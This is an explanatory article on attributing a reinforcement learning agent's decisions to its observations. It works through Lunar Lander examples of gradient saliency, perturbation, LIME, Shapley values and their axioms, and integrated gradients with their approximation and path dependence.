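# Shapley values and integrated gradients for attributing a reinforcement learning agent's decisions to its observations

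## What does it mean to attribute an agent's decision to its observations?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards and penalties how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated spacecraft. Many agents compute their actions with neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a network's weights why the agent fired an engine at one moment and left it off at the next. Feature attribution methods try to explain such decisions by dividing a number the agent computed, such as the probability of firing the engine, among the parts of its observation. Shapley values and integrated gradients are two such methods, both based on axioms that any acceptable division should satisfy. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, while integrated gradients add up a network's gradients along a path between two observations. Machine learning researchers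 first used both to explain single predictions, but an agent acts over many steps, which raises further questions.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In Lunar Lander, a small control task, an agent steers a craft down to a landing pad. Farama Foundation's official *Lunar Lander* documentation lists eight numbers that the agent receives at every step: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and two indicators of whether each leg touches the ground. Together these numbers form the observation, and each one is a feature. The state is the full condition of the environment, including everything that affects what happens next. In the default version of the task, the observation and the state are nearly the same. They differ more when the optional wind is switched on, because the wind pushes the craft but isn't among the eight numbers.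 The difference is larger still in Atari games, the old console games that researchers use as a test bed. One frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so agents take in several recent frames or carry a memory.

At each step the agent chooses one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The environment then returns a reward. The lander gains reward for being close to the pad and for moving slowly, and loses it for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3. At the end of the episode, the lander gains 100 points for a safe landing or loses 100 for a crash.

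A burst of thrust therefore costs a little now and may avert a large loss later. The return puts the two on one scale. It is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash forty steps away counts for about 67 points instead of 100.

Two functions give the expected return. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. The action-value function, or Q function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows its policy afterwards. Their difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of the action. Agents rarely have the true values, so they learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return and can be wrong. Some agents have both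 a policy network and a value network, while others learn only an estimate of Q and take the action with the highest estimated value.

### One number, divided among the features

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task for any network as assigning each feature $x_i$ of an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ a contribution $R_i$ to one chosen output $f(x)$. The chosen output is called the target, and the contributions are called attributions. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that the feature lowered it.

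Suppose, with invented figures, that a lander is dropping fast and close to the ground, and its policy gives the main engine a probability of 0.9. The average over all the states the craft passes through is 0.3. An attribution divides the difference of 0.6 among the observed features. It might assign +0.45 to vertical velocity, +0.20 to height, −0.05 to angle and nothing to the other five. The target could also be the value estimate in the same state, in which case the shares would explain that estimate instead of the engine probability. Either way, they describe the function the agent computes, not the physics of landing, so if the agent has learned something foolish, a correct attribution will reflect it.

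"Contribution" is ambiguous even in a simple linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of forecasting capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. One more unit in the second investment adds nearly ten times as much as one more unit in the first. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first supplies 1,050 of the total and the second 100. Both rankings are right, because one measures sensitivity to a small change and the other measures the effect of having a feature at its present value instead of a reference value (here zero). Shapley values and integrated gradients measure the latter kind of effect, so their attributions depend heavily on the reference.

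Each attribution explains one decision. To find out what an agent relies on in general, users usually summarise many of these attributions, but averaging can hide a feature's importance. A lander's horizontal position may raise the probability of firing the right engine on one side of the pad and lower it on the other, so its signed shares average to almost zero even though it matters in nearly every decision. If the reference is the target's own average over the same states, the sum of all features' signed shares must average exactly zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) instead shows the user a small set of representative cases, each with its own explanation. It also warns that features that matter overall may not matter in a given case, and vice versa.

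Attribution is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains a trained agent without changing it. The alternative is to build a readable agent from the start, such as one whose policy is a small decision tree. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) takes the post-hoc approach because, it notes, replacing the agent with a readable one often reduces representational power. However, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the agent and may misdescribe it, a risk avoided by using a policy that can be read directly. Feature attribution is also only one kind of explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also covers methods for finding the critical time steps in an episode and methods for finding the training data that shaped the policy.

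### Simpler methods of scoring features

Five simpler procedures serve as the usual points of comparison for Shapley values and integrated gradients.

The oldest of them uses the plain gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel of an image by $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$, the size of the change in the output per unit of change in that pixel. The justification is that a smooth function is approximately linear near any given point, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. The method is very fast because one backward pass through the network computes every score. However, the absolute value discards the sign, and the scores depend on the features' units. For example, the lander's angular velocity must be multiplied by 2.5 to get radians per second, according to the Farama Foundation. That conversion would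 divide the feature's gradient by 2.5 and could change its rank among the eight features without changing the agent's behaviour.

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, removes the dependence on units and restores the sign. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents this product, input times gradient, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Zero may mean black in an image, but for the lander it means a craft at the pad's coordinates, level and motionless, with neither leg touching the ground, which is an odd reference point for a descent. If the lander is exactly level, its angle scores zero, however strongly the policy responds to tilt. Both gradient methods also miss any influence a feature has through an inactive rectified linear unit, a common network component whose output and gradient are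 both zero for any negative input.

Perturbation saliency does without gradients: change part of the observation, run the agent again, and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small round patch of the game frame at a time. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's location uncertain and leaves the rest of the frame alone. Their score for the patch around pixel $(i,j)$ is

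$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the original input, $I'$ is the input with the patch blurred in the current frame, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities. A matching formula uses the squared change in the value estimate. With one patch every five pixels on an 80 by 80 frame, a map takes about 256 runs of the network. The squares make every score positive, so the map shows where the output is sensitive and leaves open in which direction.

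Changing one feature at a time can miss the features responsible for a decision. Suppose a policy cuts a lander's engines as soon as at least one leg touches the ground, and both legs are down. Resetting either leg indicator alone doesn't change the decision, so both indicators score zero, although ground contact is the whole reason for the decision.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Explain Your Move* that perturbation maps mark features with no bearing on the action the agent took. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen sharply lowers the value of the position and of every move in it, so earlier methods marked the queen as important to a bishop move in which it plays no part. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), turns the Q values into relative preferences with a softmax, a function that converts scores into positive numbers summing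 to one. It then measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the preference for the chosen action when a feature is removed. A second term, $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$, shrinks as the removal changes the relative preferences among the other actions. Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is the harmonic mean $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$, which is low if either term is low. The queen therefore scores low because its $\Delta p$ is small, as does a black pawn whose removal improves an alternative move, because that makes $K$ small.

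LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, in the neighbourhood of one input. It switches random subsets of the input's components off, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ the list of components that remain switched on, $g$ the linear model, and $w(z)$ a weight that decreases with distance from the original input. The fitted coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, and a cap on the number of components keeps it short enough to read. If the original model is strongly nonlinear even near that input, no linear model will match it well.

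The scores from these five procedures need not add up to the target or to any change in it, so a user can rank features by them but cannot say what fraction of a decision a feature accounts for.

### From classifiers to agents

These tools came to agents from image classification. Two years after the paper by Simonyan and colleagues, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied the plain gradient to an agent that plays the driving game Enduro and estimates value and advantage in separate streams. The value estimate was sensitive to the road, above all to the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage estimate was sensitive almost only to cars directly ahead. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) built similar maps into a tool for browsing the states that a game-playing agent passes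 through. Greydanus and colleagues turned to blurring because they found the gradient maps of agents generally poor. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes a later trend towards perturbation, mainly because it works on any model.

Shapley values came to reinforcement learning in the same way. Beechey and colleagues list papers from 2019 onwards that applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, directly to an agent's policy or value function. They object that these papers inherited the assumption that features are independent and never addressed what the resulting numbers mean for an agent. The second objection is fair, because an agent differs from a classifier in ways that matter to attribution.

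An agent's actions change what it observes next, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. For example, a lander that fires a side engine will soon observe a different angle. If angle then receives a large share of the attribution, the agent itself may have caused the tilt a second earlier. An attribution that covers only the present observation does not identify that earlier action.

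Explanations of classifiers can average over a fixed dataset, but an agent's policy also determines which states it visits, and how often. Zahavy and colleagues remark that an agent's data are not independent draws from one distribution, as is usually assumed, and any retraining changes the distribution. If an attribution compares the present output with an average over visited states, two agents with identical outputs at one observation can receive different attributions there, because they behave differently elsewhere and so visit different states.

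Finally, a decision matters through its consequences, whereas a classifier's label is right or wrong as soon as it is given. In the submarine game Seaquest, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, surfacing refills the air supply if the submarine has picked up a diver and loses a life if it has not, and a few pixels show whether it has. At many other moments the choice of action hardly matters. For one trained Seaquest agent, Wang and colleagues found that the estimated returns of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. An attribution of the best action's Q value would then mostly explain how good the situation is, and would show little about why the agent preferred that action to another. Beechey and colleagues built SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) around the difference between explaining what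 an agent does and explaining how well it performs.

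## How does the Shapley value divide a result among features?

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member receives an average of what they would add to the groups that the other members could form. When the rule is applied to an agent's decision, the members are the features of the observation, and the achievement is the target, such as the probability of firing the main engine.

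### A vote in parliament

A coalitional game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $v$. For every coalition $S$, which is a subset of the players, $v(S)$ is the amount its members would achieve without the others. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A motion passes with a simple majority, and all members vote with their party. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the parties in $S$ can pass a motion together and 0 if they can't. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, since C has 51 votes together with either A or B.

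A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in $v$ when the player joins. The Shapley value is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions to all the coalitions of other players:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Party A can join four coalitions. It adds nothing to the empty coalition, because its 49 votes are too few, and nothing to B and C together, because they already have a majority. Each of these cases has a weight of 1/3. Party A creates a majority when it joins B alone or C alone, and each of those cases has a weight of 1/6. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

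The weights come from a second form of the same formula. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each takes credit for the change in $v$ on arrival. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\bigl[v(P_i^O \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^O)\bigr]$$

Here $P_i^O$ is the set of players who arrive before player $i$ in order $O$. This set equals a given coalition $S$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders, which is the numerator of the weight in the first formula. In the parliament, the second party to arrive always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C, with 2 seats, has as much voting power as the parties with 49, because seats count in this game only if they help make a majority.

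Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where "at random" means that every coalition size is equally likely. Lunar Lander has eight features, so a feature's effect on its own, when it joins the empty coalition, has a weight of 1/8 in its attribution. Its effect when the other seven are already known has the same weight. The 35 coalitions of three other features share a weight of 1/8.

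### From players to features

To explain a policy, Beechey and colleagues treat the features as players and define $v(S)$ as the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in $S$. When the agent knows all the features, this probability is the policy's output $\pi(a \mid s)$. The policy doesn't define $v$ for smaller sets, because a network that takes eight inputs can't run on only three. Computing the attributions therefore requires a rule for hidden features, such as marginal removal, which replaces them with values drawn without regard to the known features, or conditional removal, which averages over them given the known features. Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition, $v(\emptyset)$, to zero, but Beechey and colleagues note that in machine learning it is normally the model's average output.

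In a two-feature version of the descending lander example, with invented figures, the agent fires the main engine with probability 0.3 given neither feature, 0.6 given only the vertical velocity, 0.4 given only the height, and 0.9 given both. Velocity adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after height, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. Height adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after velocity, so its attribution is 0.2. The two attributions sum to 0.6, the full rise in probability from 0.3 to 0.9.

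Some game theorists assume that merging two coalitions never reduces their total payoff, a property called superadditivity. Beechey and colleagues drop this assumption because revealing a feature can lower an action's probability, and because the Shapley formula works without it.

In the policy that cuts the engines once either leg is down, averaging over coalitions also gives credit to the two leg indicators that perturbation missed. When both legs are down and a hidden indicator counts as "not touching", the first indicator revealed determines the decision and the second adds nothing. Each is revealed first in half of the orders, so each receives half of the credit.

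Eight features form 256 coalitions, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. With thousands of pixels, there are far too many to evaluate, so users estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

### Four axioms and one solution

Other ways of dividing the total are easy to think of. The argument for this one is that no other division satisfies four axioms. Beechey and colleagues restate each of them for the probability of an action:

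- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which is the probability with all features known minus the probability with none known.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. An agent that follows one policy with probability $\alpha$ and another with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step should get the corresponding mixture of their attributions.
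- Symmetry: two features have equal attributions if adding either of them to any coalition of the others gives the same action probability.
- Nullity: a feature has an attribution of zero if adding it never changes the action probability, whichever other features the agent knows.

The restated linearity axiom applies to the mixed agent only if its game is the weighted sum of the other two agents' games, which requires the rule for hidden features to use the same distribution of states for all three. SVERL's usual rule averages over the states that each policy visits. A mixed policy generally visits states with different frequencies from either of its components, so its attributions need not be the same weighted sum of theirs.

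The uniqueness proof breaks a game down into very simple ones. For any non-empty coalition $T$, let $u_T$ be the game that pays 1 if all members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. The axioms leave no freedom in such a game. Players outside $T$ never change the payoff, so nullity gives them zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and by efficiency the shares sum to 1. Each member therefore gets $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games, apart from the constant $v(\emptyset)$, which affects no marginal contribution:

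$$v = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} c_T\,u_T, \qquad c_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S)$$

By linearity, the attributions must then be $\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} c_T/|T|$. The Shapley formula also satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies efficiency, for example, because the credits in any one order of arrival add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so their averages over all orders do too.

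The parliament is the sum of three games, one for each pair of parties, minus twice the game for all three parties. Party A's share is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before. In the lander example, velocity alone has a coefficient of 0.3, height alone has 0.1, and the pair has 0.2. The pair's coefficient measures their interaction, which is the part of the rise that needs both features. The Shapley value splits it equally between them.

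All four axioms are necessary. Taking the marginal contributions in one fixed order breaks only symmetry. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, breaks efficiency. It gives each party in the parliament 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives credit to a feature that never affects the target. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and nullity.

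### The answer is unique only for a fixed game

The theorem guarantees one division for each characteristic function but does not determine which characteristic function to use. Beechey and colleagues show how much this choice matters with an autonomous vehicle at a junction, where a sign shows the direction and distance of the destination. The vehicle turns right with certainty, but without any information it would turn left or right at random. The two features therefore divide a 0.5 increase in the probability of turning right. Suppose the vehicle would also turn at random if it knew only the distance. The direction then receives the full 0.5 and the distance receives nothing. Now suppose that knowing the distance alone would be enough to make it turn right. Direction and distance then receive 0.25 each. The observation and the action are identical in both cases, and both divisions satisfy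 every axiom. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the characteristic function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

The attributions also depend on which features are treated as players. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) add an exact copy of one feature to a model and use conditional removal, so that knowing either copy is as good as knowing both. If the lander gets a second altimeter that always agrees with the first, the policy's behaviour doesn't change, but there are now three players instead of two. Velocity comes after at least one altimeter in two thirds of the orders instead of half, and it adds more in those orders, so its attribution rises from 0.40 to about 0.43. The altimeters get about 0.08 each, or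 0.17 in total, compared with 0.20 for the single altimeter. An agent that takes in several recent game frames has a similar problem, because most pixels barely change from one frame to the next. Treating each pixel in each frame as a player can give different attributions from treating the same pixel in all frames as one player.

### Are these good axioms for explanations?

Efficiency, symmetry and nullity are clearly appealing properties for an explanation. But efficiency depends on a sensible starting point, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a model's average output may not occur in any real situation. For example, the probability of firing an engine might average 0.3 but be near 0 or 1 in every state the lander visits. Kumar and colleagues mainly criticize linearity and the average over coalitions, however.

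Without linearity, other divisions are possible. Kumar and colleagues construct one that gives zero to features that never matter and divides the total equally among the rest. So the uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on an axiom about adding games together, and it is hard to say what the sum of two games means. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein describe additivity as mathematically convenient and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms.

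Kumar and colleagues also concede that additive models need the axiom. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would expect. The equal division would give a feature with a large effect the same share as one with a tiny effect.

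They then make the same criticism of the Shapley value. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of zero. If any feature is hidden, the expected product is zero, so $v(S)$ is zero until every feature is known. The whole output is then a single interaction among all $d$ features, and each feature gets $f(x)/d$ regardless of its size. If an action's raw score were the product of tilt and angular velocity, a tilt of 0.1 and an angular velocity of 2 would each get 0.1.

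I don't consider the equal split itself an error, because replacing either factor with its average of zero makes the entire score zero.

A model that adds 0.1 for each feature would have the same attributions as the product. Removing the tilt would leave half of the score in the additive model but nothing in the product, so a user can't tell from the attributions alone which of the two models the agent has learned.

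There are two good replies to the objection about linearity. The first, a practical one, is that linearity makes attributions of related targets consistent, provided they are computed with the same rule for hidden features. Subtracting the attributions for one action's Q value from those for another's gives exactly the attributions for the difference between the two Q values, which is often what a user wants to know. This doesn't carry over to action probabilities computed from the Q values with a softmax, because the softmax isn't linear.

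The second reply is that the proof depends less on linearity than it seems to. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even when they are applied only to games formed by adding and subtracting its subgames. For an agent, a subgame is the same game with some features permanently hidden, so the axioms don't require comparisons between unrelated agents. Neyman also showed that the axiom of strong positivity can replace additivity. It requires a feature's attribution to be at least as large in one game as in another whenever its marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large.

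Strong positivity is easier to defend as a requirement on explanations. Suppose an action's raw score is 3 × velocity + tilt, and both features are one unit above their averages. The Shapley values are 3 and 1, and the equal division gives 2 to each. If the coefficient of velocity rises to 5, the equal division gives 3 to each, so tilt gains credit although its effect hasn't changed. Strong positivity rules this out. However, it rests on the assumption that credit should be based on a feature's contributions to all coalitions, and the other objection is to this assumption.

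Kumar and colleagues read each marginal contribution as an answer to why one would use a given set of features plus feature $i$ rather than that set alone. They doubt that averaging these answers gives a sensible summary, because people are selective about explanations. Their example is a beetle whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, which is not. The Shapley value divides the credit among all three. For a beetle with both mutations, in a game that has value 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are present, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This ranking agrees with the human preference, although the mutations together get a third of the credit.

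Two later papers argue the same point using logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Here, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. For example, suppose only the left leg is down and all four combinations of leg contact are equally common. The left indicator alone guarantees that the engines are off, so the right one is irrelevant. But with neither indicator known, the probability that the engines are off is 3/4, and learning only that the right leg is up lowers it to 1/2. The right indicator therefore gets a Shapley value of −1/8, and the left gets +3/8. A relevant feature can also get zero if its positive and negative contributions cancel.

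*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the problem lies in the coalitions, since game theory allows all of them and an explanation should exclude some. It concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models. That conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that attributions should reflect which features guarantee an output. The −1/8 instead correctly measures how knowing a feature changes the expected output on average. It misleads anyone who reads it as a sign that the right leg played a part in the decision.

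Dropping coalitions also has drawbacks. If only the full observation counted, both leg indicators would again get zero credit when both legs are down. Kumar and colleagues discuss a compromise that gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This requires some knowledge of what causes what, and the attributions depend on how much of it the user supplies.

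## How do integrated gradients divide a result among features?

The integrated gradients method compares the agent's observation with a reference observation, called the baseline. It moves gradually from the baseline to the observation and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because the plain gradient can be zero even for a feature that has changed the output.

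### Where the plain gradient fails

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both the plain gradient and input times gradient give the feature a score of zero, even though changing the feature from 2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

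Policies have plateaus like this one. If a softmax gives the main engine a probability $p$ of 0.999, the derivative of that probability with respect to the engine's raw score is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. The gradient can therefore be close to zero for every feature when the agent's choice is most definite.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, instead of using only the gradient at the input. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

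### The formula and its approximation

For a target $F$, an observation $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the observation. All features move together, so when one has covered a third of its distance, so have the others.

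As with input times gradient, the units of the features don't matter, but the baseline matters a great deal. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the observation gets zero credit, because the distance between the two values is zero. If both leg indicators are 0 in the baseline, they get no credit during the descent, even if the policy fires the main engine only because the legs are still in the air. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows that switching from a baseline of zeros to one of average values changes what the attributions explain about the same prediction. Some variants, such as GradientSHAP, average over many baselines.

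A computer approximates the integral by a sum over $m$ equal steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so users can check the approximation by comparing the total of the approximate attributions with this difference and adding steps if the gap is too large. In the one-input example, five steps give 0.80 and twenty-five give 0.96, while the correct total is 1. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate, because one feature's attribution may be too high by as much as another's is too low.

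### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues treat two axioms as fundamental. Sensitivity requires a feature to have a nonzero attribution if the observation and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example above. Implementation invariance requires two networks to have the same attributions if they produce the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently.

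Some methods that satisfy sensitivity violate implementation invariance. DeepLIFT, for example, carries differences from a baseline backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the networks

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

which always have the same output. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same figures for the network on the left but 2 and −1 for the one on the right. Two training runs can produce agents with different weights and identical policies, and a user who wants to understand the agents' behaviour would not want different explanations for them.

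Completeness says that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. It corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the straight line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of the features' separate effects:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)$$

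Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. This also implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the others get zero and that feature gets the whole difference.

Integrated gradients satisfy three more axioms, which resemble those of the Shapley value. Linearity and dummy, the counterpart of nullity, apply to the network's function instead of a game. Both follow from the formula, because derivatives are linear and the derivative with respect to an unused feature is zero. Symmetry preservation requires that two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the observation and equal values in the baseline. Integrated gradients meet this requirement because the two features' values stay equal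 along the straight line from the baseline to the observation.

### A gap in the proof of completeness

The derivation above assumes that $F$ has a gradient along the line, but networks with rectified linear units have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this does not guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when $F$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change is bounded, and differentiable at almost every point of the particular path.

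Common networks meet the condition on the rate of change, but the condition on the path can fail even in a simple case. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. If a policy cuts the lander's engines once at least one leg is down, the probability that the engines are off is the maximum of the two leg indicators, and the straight line from "both up" to "both down" lies on this diagonal.

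Software returns a gradient anyway. A network can compute the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, and most libraries set the gradient of a rectified linear unit at zero to zero, so the second leg gets all the credit. If the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ instead, the first leg gets it all. Both sets of attributions add up correctly and pass the completeness check, but they violate symmetry and implementation invariance.

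Replacing each rectified linear unit with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives each leg 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that the attributions of such smoothed networks approach those of the original network whenever almost all of the path avoids the kinks.

### Other paths and the link to Shapley values

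The straight line is only one way of getting from the baseline to the observation. A path method uses any path $\gamma(\alpha)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Completeness holds for the same reason as before, but the individual shares depend on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $F = x_1 x_2$ and paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. $x_1$'s attribution is the area under the path in the unit square, and $x_2$'s is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each feature half. A path that runs along the bottom edge and then up the right side has no area under it, so $x_2$ gets all of the attribution.

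That path along the edges changes $x_1$ from its baseline value to its observed value before changing $x_2$, which corresponds to one order of arrival in the Shapley value. If hidden features take their values from a single baseline, the Shapley value is the average of a feature's contribution over all $n!$ paths that change one feature at a time. Integrated gradients follow a single path through the interior.

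The function $F = x_1^2 x_2$ shows the difference. It rises from 0 at $(0,0)$ to 1 at $(1,1)$. For the Shapley value, whichever feature comes first adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and whichever comes second adds 1. Each feature therefore gets 1/2. On the straight line, both features equal $\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

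When the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $x_1^{100} x_2$, where $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the total, and call the equal Shapley division naive. The Shapley division is equal because the single-baseline Shapley value depends only on the outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and observation. At the corners of the unit square, $x_1^{100} x_2$ is identical to $x_1 x_2$. Integrated gradients also depend on how the function behaves between the corners, which is useful information only if the features can take intermediate values.

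The two methods give the same result for any function that is linear in each feature separately, including products of different features such as $x_1 x_2 x_3$. They can differ when the output curves as a single feature changes.

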